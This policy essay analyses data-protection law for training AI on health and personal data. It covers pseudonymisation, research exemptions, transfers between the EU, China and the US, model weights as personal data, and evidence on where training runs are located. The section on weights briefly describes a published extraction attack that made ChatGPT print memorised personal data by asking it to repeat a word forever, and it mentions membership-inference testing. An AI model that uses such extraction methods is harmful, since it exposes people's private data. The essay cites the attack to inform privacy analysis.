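Genetic data are harder to de-identify. Ramanan and colleagues report that biobanks and research consortia mostly use genetic data that count as de-identified, although some researchers argue that a genome is always identifiable in principle, because relatives share DNA. In 2018 American police found the Golden State Killer through a public genealogy site, even though his closest identifiable relatives there shared only a great-great-great-grandfather with him. HIPAA doesn't apply to the two big consumer testing companies, 23andMe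 and AncestryDNA, which hold data on 14 million and 25 million people respectively.

South Korea combines a research exemption with de-identification. Since 2020, controllers there have been able to use pseudonymised data without consent for scientific research, statistics and public-interest archiving. The law counts technological development and privately funded work as research, so a company can rely on the exemption to develop a product. The law still applies to pseudonymised data, however. It bans re-identification and allows only government-designated bodies to merge pseudonymised data from different companies. Individuals have little say in how the exemption is used. In July 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that customers of SK Telecom, a phone company, couldn't stop it from pseudonymising their data.

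### The SRB judgment and Article 25a

In the EU, whether pseudonymised data are personal data can depend on who holds them. The leading case began with the failure of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments from people affected by the bank's resolution. It replaced their names with codes that only it could match to people, then sent comments to the consultancy Deloitte for analysis. Five people complained that nobody had told them about the transfer, according to the law firm RPC's *CJEU clarifies when pseudonymised data counts as personal data in third‑party transfers*.

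In September 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that pseudonymised data can stop being personal data for a recipient (Wery, 2025, *Pseudonymisation*). This depends on whether the recipient has means that it is reasonably likely to use to identify the people. But the data remained personal for the SRB, which could still identify them, and the Court held that the duty to inform people depends on the controller's position when it collects the data. The SRB should therefore have told them about Deloitte, even if Deloitte couldn't have identified any of them.

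Lawmakers are now arguing over how the GDPR should treat pseudonymised data. The Commission wanted to change the definition of personal data and to decide through implementing acts when pseudonymised data stop being personal. According to IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, objected that this would let the Commission set the scope of data protection law.

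The Council instead dealt with the matter in its article on pseudonymisation, numbered 25a in its October position. As Cornelißen describes the article, pseudonymised data would not be personal data for a third party that can't identify the people behind them. If that party passed the data to someone who can, the GDPR would apply again. A processor would always stay under the GDPR. The EDPB would explain what good pseudonymisation requires.

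Passing data on could be the difficult part for AI developers. Under the June draft, giving data to a third party counted as processing personal data if it "cannot be ruled out" that the third party could identify someone. The Commission's text was more lenient, because data wouldn't become personal for the holder merely because a later recipient could identify people. Suppose a company trains a model on pseudonymised X-rays and then publishes the weights for anyone to download. If the model has memorised some images, the downloaders could include the hospital that holds the key. Under the June wording, publishing the model would then be processing personal data, even though training it might not have been.

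### From a university to a company

Suppose a university in Stockholm gets ethics approval to study how early AI can detect lung cancer. The hospital sends it 200,000 X-rays labelled with codes and keeps the key that links the codes to patients. The university decides how to run the study, so it is the controller of its copy, to the extent that the X-rays count as personal data when the university holds them. Two years later, the company with the health chatbot asks to train on the dataset at a Swedish subsidiary, so no data would cross a border.

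The company could join the study. If it helps decide the aims and methods, it and the university become joint controllers and are both responsible for the data. The ethics approval has to cover the company's role. The research exemption then covers the company's work on the study, but not its later reuse of the X-rays to train its chatbot.

The company could instead license the university's dataset for its own use. Once it starts deciding what to do with its copy, it is responsible for everything it does with the data, while the university is responsible for having shared them. The university's exemption doesn't transfer to the company, because it depends on the purpose for which the data are used. The company would need its own legal basis and its own exception for health data. It could seek ethics approval for research of its own, but improving a commercial chatbot may not qualify.

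The company's better argument relies on the SRB judgment. If it can't reasonably identify the patients, the X-rays aren't personal data in its hands, and it doesn't need an exemption. A start-up with no other data might well succeed with this argument. The chatbot company is in a weaker position because its users upload their own X-rays, some from accounts in their real names, and a network like the one from Erlangen could match these to the patients' X-rays. A contractual promise not to match them would help, but the Court has treated identification as unlikely where the law forbids it or where it is practically impossible, and a contract doesn't meet either condition.

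Finally, the company could leave the dataset where it is and license a model that the university has trained on it. If the weights count as anonymous, the GDPR doesn't govern the company's use of the model, and the university's training was lawful research anyway. This is the easiest way for a product to benefit from an exemption. But a company that commissioned the training and set its aims would probably have been a controller from the start.

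The answer would differ in other countries. A Japanese university couldn't use the academic exemption to supply the data for product development. A British company could claim the research exemption if it could show a public interest. An American university could de-identify the X-rays under HIPAA and would then not need an exemption.

### Is this data laundering?

Sometimes a university or non-profit collects data under lenient research rules, often with a company's money or computers, and the company then uses the result in a product. Critics call this "data laundering", a phrase the technology writer Andy Baio popularised in 2022. One of his examples was LAION, a German non-profit that compiled links to billions of captioned images with funding from Stability AI, which used the collection to train its image generator. That year, an artist found that the collection included photographs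 her doctor had taken for her medical file.

A Hamburg court considered a version of the charge under copyright law in 2024. A photographer had sued LAION for copying one of his pictures. The court held that LAION could rely on the copyright exception for research even though companies later used its dataset, because LAION had published the dataset for free and no company had decisive influence over LAION. A data protection court might not follow this reasoning, because photographers can reserve their rights in a picture, while patients usually don't know that their scans are in a dataset. Still, the ruling shows that a court can treat collecting data as research even if companies later use the data.

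The argument for letting companies use research exemptions is that medical research depends on them. Universities rarely have the money to run large trials or take a diagnostic tool through approval, and patients don't benefit from a finding until someone turns it into a product. The German conservative Axel Voss, whose amendment Wyber quotes, wants to define research by its "purpose, methodology and contribution to knowledge", regardless of who carries it out.

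Voss is right that companies can do real research, which is a reason to let them use the exemption under the same safeguards as universities. Critics complain that those safeguards fall away when the data move. The Health Data Space answers both sides fairly well because it admits companies but keeps the records in a controlled system. Its weakness is that trained models can leave that system, and a good test for whether they have memorised records would matter more than a better definition of research.

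It is hard to say how often data make this journey, because many agreements between universities and companies are private. The known cases range widely:

- The University of Chicago's medical centre gave Google years of patient records, without names but with dates and doctors' notes, to develop predictive models. A former patient sued in 2019, and an appeals court held in 2023 that he couldn't, because he hadn't shown any harm.
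- Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer hospital, gave the start-up Paige.AI exclusive rights to about 25 million tissue slides. Its own pathologists objected in 2018, partly because hospital insiders had a stake in the company.
- Truveta, a company that American hospital groups own, licenses de-identified records of more than 100 million patients.
- Orchid Health, a private company, uses published results of genetic studies to score embryos for disease risk. Ramanan and colleagues give this as an example of research on volunteers' DNA reaching a commercial service with little oversight, although the company needs only the results and not the volunteers' records.

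Truveta's size suggests that American companies get most of their health data openly, through de-identification, and have little need to launder it through universities. Companies have more reason to do so where a university may use data that a company may not, as in Japan or under some European national laws.

The best systematic evidence concerns images of people. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) traced the use of three image datasets, built for recognising faces and tracking people on camera, in nearly 1,000 research papers. The creators had withdrawn two of the datasets in 2019, but researchers kept using copies and altered versions. Some models trained on non-commercial data also circulated under licences that appeared to allow commercial use. The study covered papers, so it doesn't show how many products contain such models. For European health records, counting permitted uses should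 become easier after 2029, when the bodies that grant permits under the Health Data Space will have to publish those permits.

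## What happens when sensitive data must cross a border to be trained on?

Even with a legal basis and a research exemption, a hospital may be unable to send its records to a company abroad that wants to train on them, because rules on cross-border transfers also apply. In the EU, the hospital must make sure that its patients' data keep about the same protection abroad as at home. In China, the procedure depends mainly on how many people the data describe and how sensitive the data are. In the United States, the hospital mostly has to know who will receive the data.

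Suppose one of these hospitals has chest scans and whole genomes from 12,000 patients, and a company abroad wants to use them to train a model that predicts lung disease. The hospital has replaced the patients' names with codes and kept the key that links the two.

### Remote access

Under the GDPR, personal data can be transferred abroad without anyone copying a file. The European Data Protection Board's 2023 guidelines say a transfer happens when an organisation covered by the GDPR discloses personal data, or makes it available, to another controller or processor outside the European Economic Area. If medical scans stay on a server in Stockholm and an engineer at a Californian company opens them to see why a model misreads them, that counts as a transfer. Remote access is included because someone who can view a record can usually copy it, and the authorities where that person works may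 be able to demand it.

Data is legally transferred only if the recipient is a separate organisation. A Stockholm radiologist who opens the scans from a hotel in Boston isn't transferring them, although the hospital must still keep the data secure. Companies in the same corporate group count as separate organisations. In May 2025, the Irish data protection authority fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could access European users' data remotely and TikTok hadn't shown that the data kept EU-level protection there. TikTok appealed.

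The EDPB doesn't count it as a transfer when people give their own data directly to a foreign company, because no organisation in Europe is exporting the data. On that view, a Californian chatbot company needs no transfer tool for questions typed by users in Lyon, though the GDPR still applies to it directly. Berlin's data protection commissioner took a stricter line in June 2025, when she said DeepSeek was unlawfully sending German users' data to China and reported the app to Apple and Google.

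China's regulator also treats data as exported if they stay on a Chinese server but someone abroad can query or download them. The American rules cover "logical or physical access". CCIA (2024), a trade association of technology companies, criticised that definition at the draft stage for how much it could cover when combined with the rule's other terms. Keeping the data at home and letting foreign engineers log in therefore doesn't avoid the transfer rules in any of the three jurisdictions.

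### How the EU rules work

The simplest way to send data out of the EU is under an adequacy decision, a finding by the European Commission that another country's protection is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. Japan, South Korea and the UK have one. A hospital can send data to these countries much as it would to another member state, if it may lawfully share the data at all.

Without an adequacy decision, the hospital usually signs standard contractual clauses drafted by the Commission, in which the recipient promises to protect the data and to tell the hospital if a government demands them. Corporate groups can instead use binding internal rules approved by regulators. The GDPR also has exceptions, including one for patients who explicitly agree after learning of the risks, but the EDPB reads them narrowly. These rules apply even to a single patient's scan.

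Contracts don't bind foreign governments. Max Schrems, who later founded noyb, complained about Facebook's data transfers to the United States in 2013, after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance. The Court of Justice struck down the first EU-US arrangement, Safe Harbour, in 2015 and its successor, Privacy Shield, in 2020. Both failed because American surveillance law went too far and Europeans had no proper legal remedy against it.

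The 2020 *Schrems II* judgment left the standard clauses valid but made them harder to use. An exporter now has to check whether the destination country's law would override the contract. If so, the exporter must add safeguards or stop the transfer. A hospital's lawyers may therefore have to assess another country's surveillance powers before the hospital's scans can be used to train a model there.

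For training, much depends on whether the recipient needs the data in the clear. If it does, and the foreign authorities' surveillance powers go too far, the EDPB's 2021 recommendations say it couldn't think of any technical measure that would work. The recommendations accept coding as an effective safeguard if the key stays in the EU and the foreign authorities couldn't identify anyone even with other information they hold. The coded scans might meet those conditions, but the genomes probably wouldn't, because a genome can be matched to relatives' DNA without the key.

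### Does the Data Privacy Framework still stand?

The Commission's third arrangement with the United States, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, took effect in July 2023. American companies join by certifying that they follow its principles, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection regulator, enforces those promises. To prepare for the framework, President Biden had issued an executive order that limited intelligence gathering and led to a new Data Protection Review Court for complaints from Europeans.

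A hospital in Stockholm can send a dataset without contract clauses to an American company that has joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. The Framework covers coded research data even if the American recipient doesn't have the key. Most American universities and non-profit hospitals can't join because the Federal Trade Commission generally has no authority over them, so they rely on contract clauses to receive the data.

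Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the Framework. He argued that the Review Court wasn't independent and that American agencies could collect data in bulk without prior authorisation. The General Court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025 (Wery, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*, 2025). It found judicial review after the fact sufficient for bulk collection, and it assessed American protection as it stood in July 2023. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice and, as of November 2026, was still waiting for a ruling (Duball, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, 2026).

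The newer threat comes from the US Supreme Court, which on 29 June 2026 upheld President Trump's removal of an FTC commissioner without cause in *Trump v. Slaughter*. EU treaties require an independent authority to oversee data protection. In *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026), noyb counts 259 references to the FTC in the Commission's decision and calls on the Commission to withdraw it. The group adds that the Review Court is part of the Justice Department and that its independence depends on an executive order the president can change at any time.

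The EDPB asked the Commission in July to review the Framework. Its chair, Anu Talus, pointed out that the decision explicitly relies on limits to the president's power to remove commissioners. At a conference in November, the American official in charge of the Framework replied that the FTC can still enforce companies' promises. It can, but noyb objects that the president may now be able to stop it. The Commission's representative, Louisa Klingvall, said the assessment was continuing and that the ruling mainly concerned the commercial side of the Framework, not government access to data.

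Klingvall's distinction matters to anyone who relies on contract clauses. If the Court of Justice struck down the Framework only because of the FTC, the clauses would survive, since they depend on other authorities. If it found the Review Court inadequate, the clauses would be at risk too, because exporters use Biden's order to justify them.

Duball reports that Schrems was drafting a new challenge in August but hadn't filed it by November. It could be more dangerous than Latombe's appeal because the Court would have to consider the *Slaughter* ruling. In the first *Schrems* case, the Court held that when a national court questions the validity of an adequacy decision, it must take account of what has happened since the decision was adopted.

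The EU–US Data Privacy Framework is currently valid, and more than 3,700 organisations take part. A later annulment would pose less risk to an AI developer than to a cloud provider, because the developer may need the dataset only once. After *Schrems II*, the Irish authority fined Meta €1.2 billion for transfers it made after the judgment, not for earlier ones under Privacy Shield. If the Court annulled the Framework in 2027, a company that had imported scans in 2026 to train a model might have to return or delete them, but it would already have the model.

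### How the Chinese rules work

China's current thresholds date from March 2024, when the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, relaxed its earlier rules. An organisation counts the people whose data it has sent abroad since 1 January of the current year:

- Below 100,000 people, ordinary personal data can leave without a special procedure.
- From 100,000 up to 1 million people, the exporter needs a standard contract filed with the regulator or a certificate from an approved body.
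- From 1 million people, it has to pass a government security assessment.
- Sensitive data need a contract or certificate from the first person and a security assessment from 10,000 people.

China exempts some data exports, such as those needed to book a foreign hotel or manage staff. It also exempts data that a company collects abroad, processes in China and sends out again without adding Chinese personal data. A European hospital could therefore have its scans labelled in Shanghai and get them back without a Chinese export procedure, though it would need a GDPR transfer tool to send them there. Operators of critical infrastructure must undergo a security assessment for most exports of personal data, as must anyone exporting "important data", a category tied to national security and the economy. Some sectors have separate rules, including the car industry, where the rules affect Tesla.

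The numbers determine which procedure applies, but approval isn't guaranteed. In a security assessment, officials consider the purpose of the export, the destination's laws and the risk to China's national security. An exporter may not split a dataset into smaller batches to stay below the threshold. It usually also needs each person's separate consent to the transfer, which is hard for a hospital to get from patients it scanned years ago.

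Genomes fall under a second set of rules, on human genetic resources, which the National Health Commission now administers. Foreign organisations, and companies in China that they control, may not collect or store Chinese genetic material or send it abroad. They have to work with a Chinese institution, and joint research generally needs government approval. A Chinese institution that gives genetic information to a foreign one must report this beforehand and submit a backup copy. Under implementing rules from 2023, it must also pass a security review if the information includes genomes or exomes (the protein-coding parts of genomes) from more than 500 people. Those rules don't count medical images as genetic information, so a hospital has to follow different procedures for scans and genomes.

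### How the American rules work

Since 8 April 2025, the Justice Department's Data Security Program has limited who can buy de-identified patient records from American hospitals, which health-privacy law alone would let them sell to anyone. The program's final rule (Department of Justice, 2025), issued under Executive Order 14117, covers deals that give six "countries of concern", or "covered persons" connected to them, access to Americans' sensitive data in bulk. The six countries are China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela.

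Covered persons include companies based in one of the six countries, companies at least half owned by those companies, foreign employees of either, and people who live mainly in the six countries. Nationality alone doesn't decide who is covered, so a Chinese citizen living in Boston generally counts as a US person, as does a Chinese company's American subsidiary. The subsidiary can train a model in the United States on Americans' health records, but it can't let its parent company see them.

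The fact sheet Department of Justice's *Justice Department Issues Final Rule to Address Urgent National Security Risks* gives these thresholds, which apply to all the data that one party has given another over twelve months:

| Data about Americans | Counts as bulk above |
|---|---|
| Genomes | 100 people |
| Other large-scale molecular data, such as protein profiles | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers | 1,000 people |
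| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health records | 10,000 people |
| Financial records | 10,000 people |
| Certain identifiers, such as names linked to social security numbers | 100,000 people |

If a dataset combines several types of data, the lowest threshold applies to all of it. According to the questions and answers in the Department of Justice's *Data Security Program* (2025), anonymised, pseudonymised, de-identified and encrypted data all count, because a hostile government could combine them with other data to identify people. Consent doesn't exempt data either, so even an American willing to share her genome with a laboratory in Beijing can't authorise her hospital to include it in a bulk sale.

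How strict the rule is depends on the type of deal. The rule prohibits selling or licensing bulk data to a covered person. It allows hiring a covered person as a supplier or employee, or accepting its investment, if the American side follows federal security requirements, which include masking and encryption. A Chinese cloud company could therefore store encrypted scans, but it would struggle to train on them, because ordinary training needs readable data. For bulk genomes, the rule prohibits supplier, employment and investment deals even with these protections.

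The exemptions for research are narrower than they first look:

- **Federal grants.** A hospital with a federal grant for genomic research can give a Chinese laboratory access to genomes as part of the funded work. If the grant pays only for equipment, the same contract is prohibited.
- **Clinical trials and product approval.** The rule exempts trials regulated by the Food and Drug Administration. A company can also send de-identified data to a Chinese regulator that requires them before approving a drug or a medical device.

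The rule has no general exemption for privately funded research, but it leaves out data that are already public, including data in unrestricted open-access repositories. The chest X-rays that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) published appear to qualify, so a Chinese laboratory can still train on them.

In April 2025 the NIH separately barred institutions in the same six countries from its controlled-access databases, which hold genomes and other data that researchers must apply to use. A Chinese university therefore can't get those data by applying to the NIH, even for work that involves no commercial deal.

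The Data Security Program still has gaps. In one of the Justice Department's examples, a company that sells DNA tests stores its customers' genomes with a foreign cloud provider that isn't a covered person. The provider then hires database managers who live in China. Neither contract breaks the rule unless it was arranged to evade the ban. The program also does little about non-personal training data. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, writes that American firms sell specially built training data to Chinese AI labs and argues that the government could use existing law to stop these sales.

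Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison, but the Department of Justice told companies that it wouldn't prioritise civil cases before 8 July 2025 if they were making a good-faith effort to comply. Requirements to audit restricted deals took effect that October. According to *DOJ Poised to Pounce on Data Security Violators*, officials were already looking for possible violations in 2025. The program's web page, *Data Security*, lists rules and guidance but no case against a violator, so it is hard to tell how strictly the department enforces the rules.

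### Four routes for the 12,000 patients

Here is what the company would face on each route, if it wanted to buy or license the whole dataset.

| Route | Main rule | Scans | Genomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| US to China | Data Security Program | Prohibited above 10,000 people | Prohibited above 100 people |
| China to US | Data export rules and genetic resources rules | Security assessment from 10,000 people | Also a security review above 500 people |
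| EU to US | GDPR | Framework membership or another transfer tool from the first patient | Same |
| US to EU | Data Security Program | Ban on resale to countries of concern, above 10,000 people | Same clause, above 100 people |

**For a sale from the US to China**, the number of genomes alone is 120 times the threshold. The program would still apply without the genomes, because the 12,000 scans also exceed the limit for health records. If the hospital sold the scans of only 9,000 patients, the program wouldn't apply, unless the hospital had sold the same buyer more within the year.

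**From China to the US**, the transfer isn't banned outright, but the hospital needs separate permissions from two authorities. If it cut the dataset to 9,000 patients, it could file a contract or get a certificate for the scans instead of going through a security assessment, although regulators might ask why it had made the cut. The genomes would still need a security review. The Justice Department's program doesn't apply to data entering the US, because it covers only access by countries of concern and covered persons.

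**From the EU to the US**, the rules apply regardless of the number of patients. If the company belongs to the Data Privacy Framework, the transfer itself is easy, but it is harder for the hospital to find a legal basis and an exception for health data. If the recipient is an American university, the hospital has to sign standard contractual clauses and assess American surveillance law.

When data is sold from the US to the EU, a German buyer must promise not to pass it on to a country of concern or a covered person. The American seller must report any suspected breach within 14 days. An American hospital that only hires a German cloud company to run the training doesn't need this clause.

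The GDPR does complicate the data's return to Boston, because it applies to the German cloud company's work whoever the patients are. Unless the data count as anonymous, returning them is a transfer from the EU, and the cloud company may need contract clauses with the hospital that sent them.

A developer that wanted to train on patient data from the United States, the EU and China could combine it in the United States or the EU, if the Chinese authorities agreed. It couldn't do so in China, because the American data couldn't be sent there. These rules favour training in the West, but only for this kind of data. The American program mostly doesn't cover ordinary public web pages.

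### Does exporting the weights export the data?

The company could also train the model on the hospital's computers and take only the weights back to its own country. Whether the transfer rules apply then depends on whether the weights contain personal data, the point on which Hamburg's authority and the EDPB disagree.

Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a 2024 paper that a language model's weights don't hold personal data. A model breaks text into tokens, which are often shorter than a word, and its weights record only numerical relationships between them. The authority didn't accept that extracting a memorised passage proves otherwise, partly because extraction attacks can take disproportionate effort. People can still assert their rights over what a chatbot receives and produces. On this view, a company could export the weights without a transfer tool, even if the training had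 been unlawful.

Under the EDPB's test, the likelihood of getting personal data out of a model must be insignificant for everyone in the training data, taking into account all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Developers have to document how they chose and filtered the data, what they did to limit memorisation, and how well the model resisted known attacks. The result also depends on who can access the model, so a model may pass if only the hospital can use it but fail if it is published.

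The EDPB has the better argument. A compressed photograph of a face doesn't look like a face, but it is still personal data if someone can restore it. In 2023, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got ChatGPT to print memorised training text, including real people's contact details, by asking it to repeat a single word forever. Hamburg accurately describes how the weights work, but doesn't explain why that should matter to someone whose phone number the model prints. The drawback of the EDPB's test is that attacks improve, so a model that counts as anonymous in 2026 may not in 2028.

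A model that looks at a scan and returns only the probability of lung disease reveals little about any patient, though an attacker might still work out whether someone's scan was in the training set. The EDPB expects developers to test for this attack. A model that generates artificial scans or genomes is riskier, because it might reproduce a real patient's data. If its weights aren't anonymous, the hospital needs the same transfer tool for them as for the scans. It is less clear whether publishing the weights for anyone to download counts as a transfer. The Court of Justice held in 2003 that putting personal data on a web page isn't in itself a transfer to every country where people can open it, but that case was about a parish website in Sweden and may not extend to model weights.

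The Justice Department reaches a similar result in a different way. In one example in its rule, a Chinese company's American subsidiary trains a chatbot on Americans' health data and sells subscriptions worldwide, including to its parent. The subsidiary knows or should know that the chatbot can reproduce the training data when prompted, so the department treats the subscription as a prohibited sale of the data. In another example, a Chinese firm's subsidiary licenses an American gambling company's algorithm to obtain the underlying data, which the algorithm can reveal. The department treats this as prohibited evasion of the rule.

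The American test depends on what the developer knew or should have known, while the EDPB's depends on how likely a leak is. The American test also covers de-identified records, so removing names from the training data doesn't exempt a developer. The developer has to make sure that the model doesn't output the records, or keep covered persons from using it. The ban on data sales covers sales, licences and similar commercial transactions, so it may not apply to free downloads.

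In a 2025 notice, the NIH treated generative models trained on its controlled-access genomes as derivatives of those genomes and told researchers not to share the models or their weights outside the approved project. But China's 2024 export provisions contain no rule on weights. A Chinese hospital that trained the lung model itself could argue that it was exporting software, though this would be risky if the model could reproduce its patients' genomes.

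## Do developers move training runs to permissive countries?

Politicians and executives often claim that strict rules drive AI development abroad. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, and Enrico Letta, a former Italian prime minister, both made similar arguments in 2024 reports on the EU economy. Tomić and Dragičević (2026) point out in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* that both reports rely on anecdotes.

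To say that a developer moved a training run because of data law is to say that it would have trained the model in country A but trained it in country B instead because of A's data law. This excludes a company that has always trained in Texas and does so again, and a company in Paris that trains in Texas because someone there has 10,000 spare chips.

The best evidence would be a contract, an internal memo or an engineer's account that gives data law as the reason for moving a training run. Failing that, a researcher could look for a country that tightened its data law on a known date, and check whether its developers then moved more runs abroad than similar developers elsewhere, while chip supply and power prices stayed the same. Both are hard to get because developers seldom disclose where they train, let alone why.

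Executives' disclosures mostly concern decisions other than where to train models. Tomić and Dragičević note that Elon Musk blamed the GDPR for limits on the European data that his company X uses for training, and that Meta and Apple blamed EU rules when they discussed releasing AI products there. Companies can change which data they use or where they sell products without moving any chips.

### Why moving the servers may not help

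Whether the GDPR applies to a training run depends on where the company and its customers are, not where the computers are. Suppose a company in Paris sells a chatbot across Europe and wants to train it on its customers' conversations. If it rents chips from a cloud company in Texas, it still needs the same legal basis and has to respect its customers' objections, and it also needs a transfer tool to send the conversations there.

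Moving also does little to help developers train on hospital records, where national rules differ most. A law that forbids a hospital to use its records for training at home will usually forbid exporting them for the same purpose. Public web pages don't need exporting, because anyone can copy them from anywhere. Relocation would help only with data that a company may lawfully export but may not lawfully train on at home, and there can't be much such data in the EU.

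A team can choose which hospital it works with, though. If Swedish ethics approval is easier to get than the consent of every patient in Dublin, researchers may work with a Swedish hospital instead. The model would then learn from different patients' lung data, but it might still be trained in the same place.

A developer that moved training abroad to escape the GDPR would also have to give up its European base and a market of about 450 million people. Few large companies would do that to avoid the cost of complying with one law. A national block like Italy's on DeepSeek also has the same effect on the developer wherever it trained the model.

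This constraint affects only developers who want European customers and expect regulators to act. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024) collected 1,730 published GDPR fines, a quarter of which were below €2,000. A small developer might reasonably conclude that regulators won't examine its training data, but then it has little reason to move, since it can take the same risk at home.

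### Where the large clusters are

The United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025 and China had 15%, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. GPUs are the chips that do most AI training. Germany, Japan and France, which used to be leaders in scientific supercomputing, now play marginal roles.

Xie, Bistline and colleagues reached a similar result by a different method in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026). They compiled an inventory of 9,946 data centres and identified the AI-oriented ones from public evidence and from features such as dense racks and liquid cooling. The AI-oriented centres had a capacity of 13.8 gigawatts in 2024, 67% of it in the United States. Texas alone had 1.9 gigawatts. In its *Compute Forecast*, the forecasting project Europe 2031 predicts that all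 of Europe will have about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026, though it counts data centres differently. All these figures combine training with inference, the work of answering users, so they are only a rough guide to where developers train.

The American lead in AI computing is too old for the GDPR to have caused it, although it fits the relocation claim in that the United States has no general federal privacy law. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the United States already had about 70% of the computing performance in the paper's dataset at the start of 2019, seven months after the GDPR took effect, and companies had planned many of those machines earlier. By March 2025 the share was around 75%.

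China's share rose from about 20% in 2019 to about 40% at the start of 2022, then fell to 15%. The fall is weak evidence that privacy law drove developers abroad. China's general privacy law took effect in November 2021, just before the fall, but the United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, which is a much more direct reason for a country to have fewer of them. The 40% may also be an artefact of patchy data.

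Where developers train models depends a good deal on money. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All five also have large European businesses, and the GDPR applies to those businesses wherever the companies build data centers.

Power may matter even more at the moment, because a company can write its legal assessment during construction but can't start training until the site has electricity. Xie and colleagues report that new transmission lines can take four to eight years to build in advanced economies, while gas turbines can be installed within weeks. Some developers therefore generate electricity on site. Epoch AI's cluster data include a site that Meta planned in Louisiana with three gas turbines totaling 2.26 gigawatts.

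Data law doesn't make the Nordic countries an obvious choice within Europe, because the GDPR applies across the EU and in Norway. Yet Europe 2031 finds that most European AI computing is now in the Nordics, and it expects France to have 37% by 2031. The Nordics have plenty of hydropower, and France has nuclear plants. Xie and colleagues put emissions from electricity at about 7 grams per kilowatt-hour in Sweden and 43 in France, compared with 554 in Poland.

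Data law could still be a smaller influence. Founders who expected trouble with European data law may have started their companies in California, so they never had a European training run to move. A map of clusters can't show how many such companies there are.

### What the GDPR did to ordinary firms' computing

Demirer and colleagues have the best data on how firms changed their computing after the GDPR. One of the largest cloud providers gave them its customer records from 2015 to 2021, which show how much data each firm stored, how much processing it used, and in which data centres.

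They compared about 16,000 firms that had used only European data centres before the GDPR with about 16,000 that had used only American ones. This difference-in-differences design measures the change in the European firms' usage after May 2018 relative to the change among American firms, with separate trends for each industry and for lighter and heavier cloud users. The two groups had followed similar trends before the law took effect, which makes it more plausible that the GDPR caused the later gap. The main comparison stops in March 2020, before the pandemic could distort it.

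In the second year of the GDPR, European firms stored about 23% less data than comparable American firms and used about 14% less computing (26% and 15% if the logarithmic estimates are read directly as percentages). Storage may have grown in both places, but more slowly in Europe, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that European firms deleted data.

The study has some evidence that the missing 15% of computing didn't go to America. European firms were less likely than American ones to leave the cloud after the GDPR, and the results were similar among firms that used no other provider. Domestic European firms were also no more likely than American ones to become multinational, which in this study means using data centres on both continents. This suggests that most of these firms reduced their computing rather than moving it elsewhere.

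Demirer and colleagues then estimated what the GDPR cost these firms. In their model, firms combine data and computing to produce "information", and the GDPR acts as a surcharge on the data. To explain why European firms came to use less data for each unit of computing, the surcharge would have to average 22%.

Data make up 23% of the cost of producing information and computing makes up the other 77%, so a 22% surcharge on data raises the cost of information by only 3.9% on average. Firms can't avoid much of this increase by buying more computing in place of data, because each is of little use without the other. Information is a small part of what most firms spend, so their total costs rise by even less.

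| Industry | Rise in the cost of data | Rise in the cost of information | Information as a share of spending | Rise in production costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 28.1% | 5.3% | 11.8% | 0.62% |
| Services | 20.3% | 3.3% | 5.0% | 0.16% |
| Manufacturing | 15.3% | 2.5% | 3.1% | 0.08% |

The last column is roughly the product of the two before it. For a software firm, a 5.3% rise in a cost that makes up 11.8% of spending raises total spending by about 0.6%. The shares are approximate because they come from industry data on revenue, and the estimate leaves out fixed costs such as hiring a data protection officer. Across the European firms in these industries, the increase adds up to about €18 billion a year.

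Data and computing make up most of an AI developer's spending on a model, unlike a typical software firm's spending. If a developer spends 90% of its budget on computing and 10% on data, a 22% surcharge on the data would raise the cost of the model by about 2%. That is more than the 0.6% for an ordinary software firm, but hardly enough to justify moving to another continent.

However, the 22% surcharge doesn't describe a ban well. If no company may lawfully train on a hospital's archive, the loss depends on what the model would have learned from it.

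The bigger gap is that Demirer and colleagues excluded multinational firms, defined as those that used data centres in both Europe and the United States before the GDPR, because the law covers only some of their data. These firms can relocate most easily. A company that already rents servers in Frankfurt and Virginia could move a job between them in an afternoon, and the main results wouldn't include the move. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't study this kind of shift and may therefore understate the GDPR's overall effect.

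The effect may be smaller for multinationals, which tend to be large. The estimated surcharge falls from 29% for the smallest fifth of firms to 14% for the largest, perhaps because big companies can afford better lawyers and systems. Large firms therefore have less to gain from moving, but moving also costs them less, and a study of domestic firms can measure only the potential gain.

Training is probably also easier to move than most of the computing in the study. Firms usually choose a data centre near their users because distance slows down websites and apps. Nobody is waiting for a training run to respond, so a developer can train a model on the other side of the world. And the main comparison ends more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, when few of these customers can have been training large language models.

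### Patents and research spending

Frey, Presidente and Andres (2024), in *Data-Biased Innovation*, used AI patent applications from 57 countries and 76 industries between 2010 and 2021 to study how the GDPR affected what firms were trying to build. They sorted AI methods by how much data they need and compared applicants with more and less exposure to EU markets. After the GDPR, the more exposed applicants filed more patents on data-saving methods and fewer on data-intensive ones. AI patenting in the EU also seems to have fallen overall, while established companies became more dominant.

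Switching to methods that need less data is an alternative to leaving, so this finding fits the view that developers mostly adapt where they are. But the effect came mainly from firms based in the EU, even though American firms with European customers are also subject to the GDPR. Either regulators put less pressure on foreign firms, or foreign firms can more easily develop their methods on data from people outside the EU. Either would make it an advantage to be based elsewhere, which is close to what supporters of the relocation claim believe.

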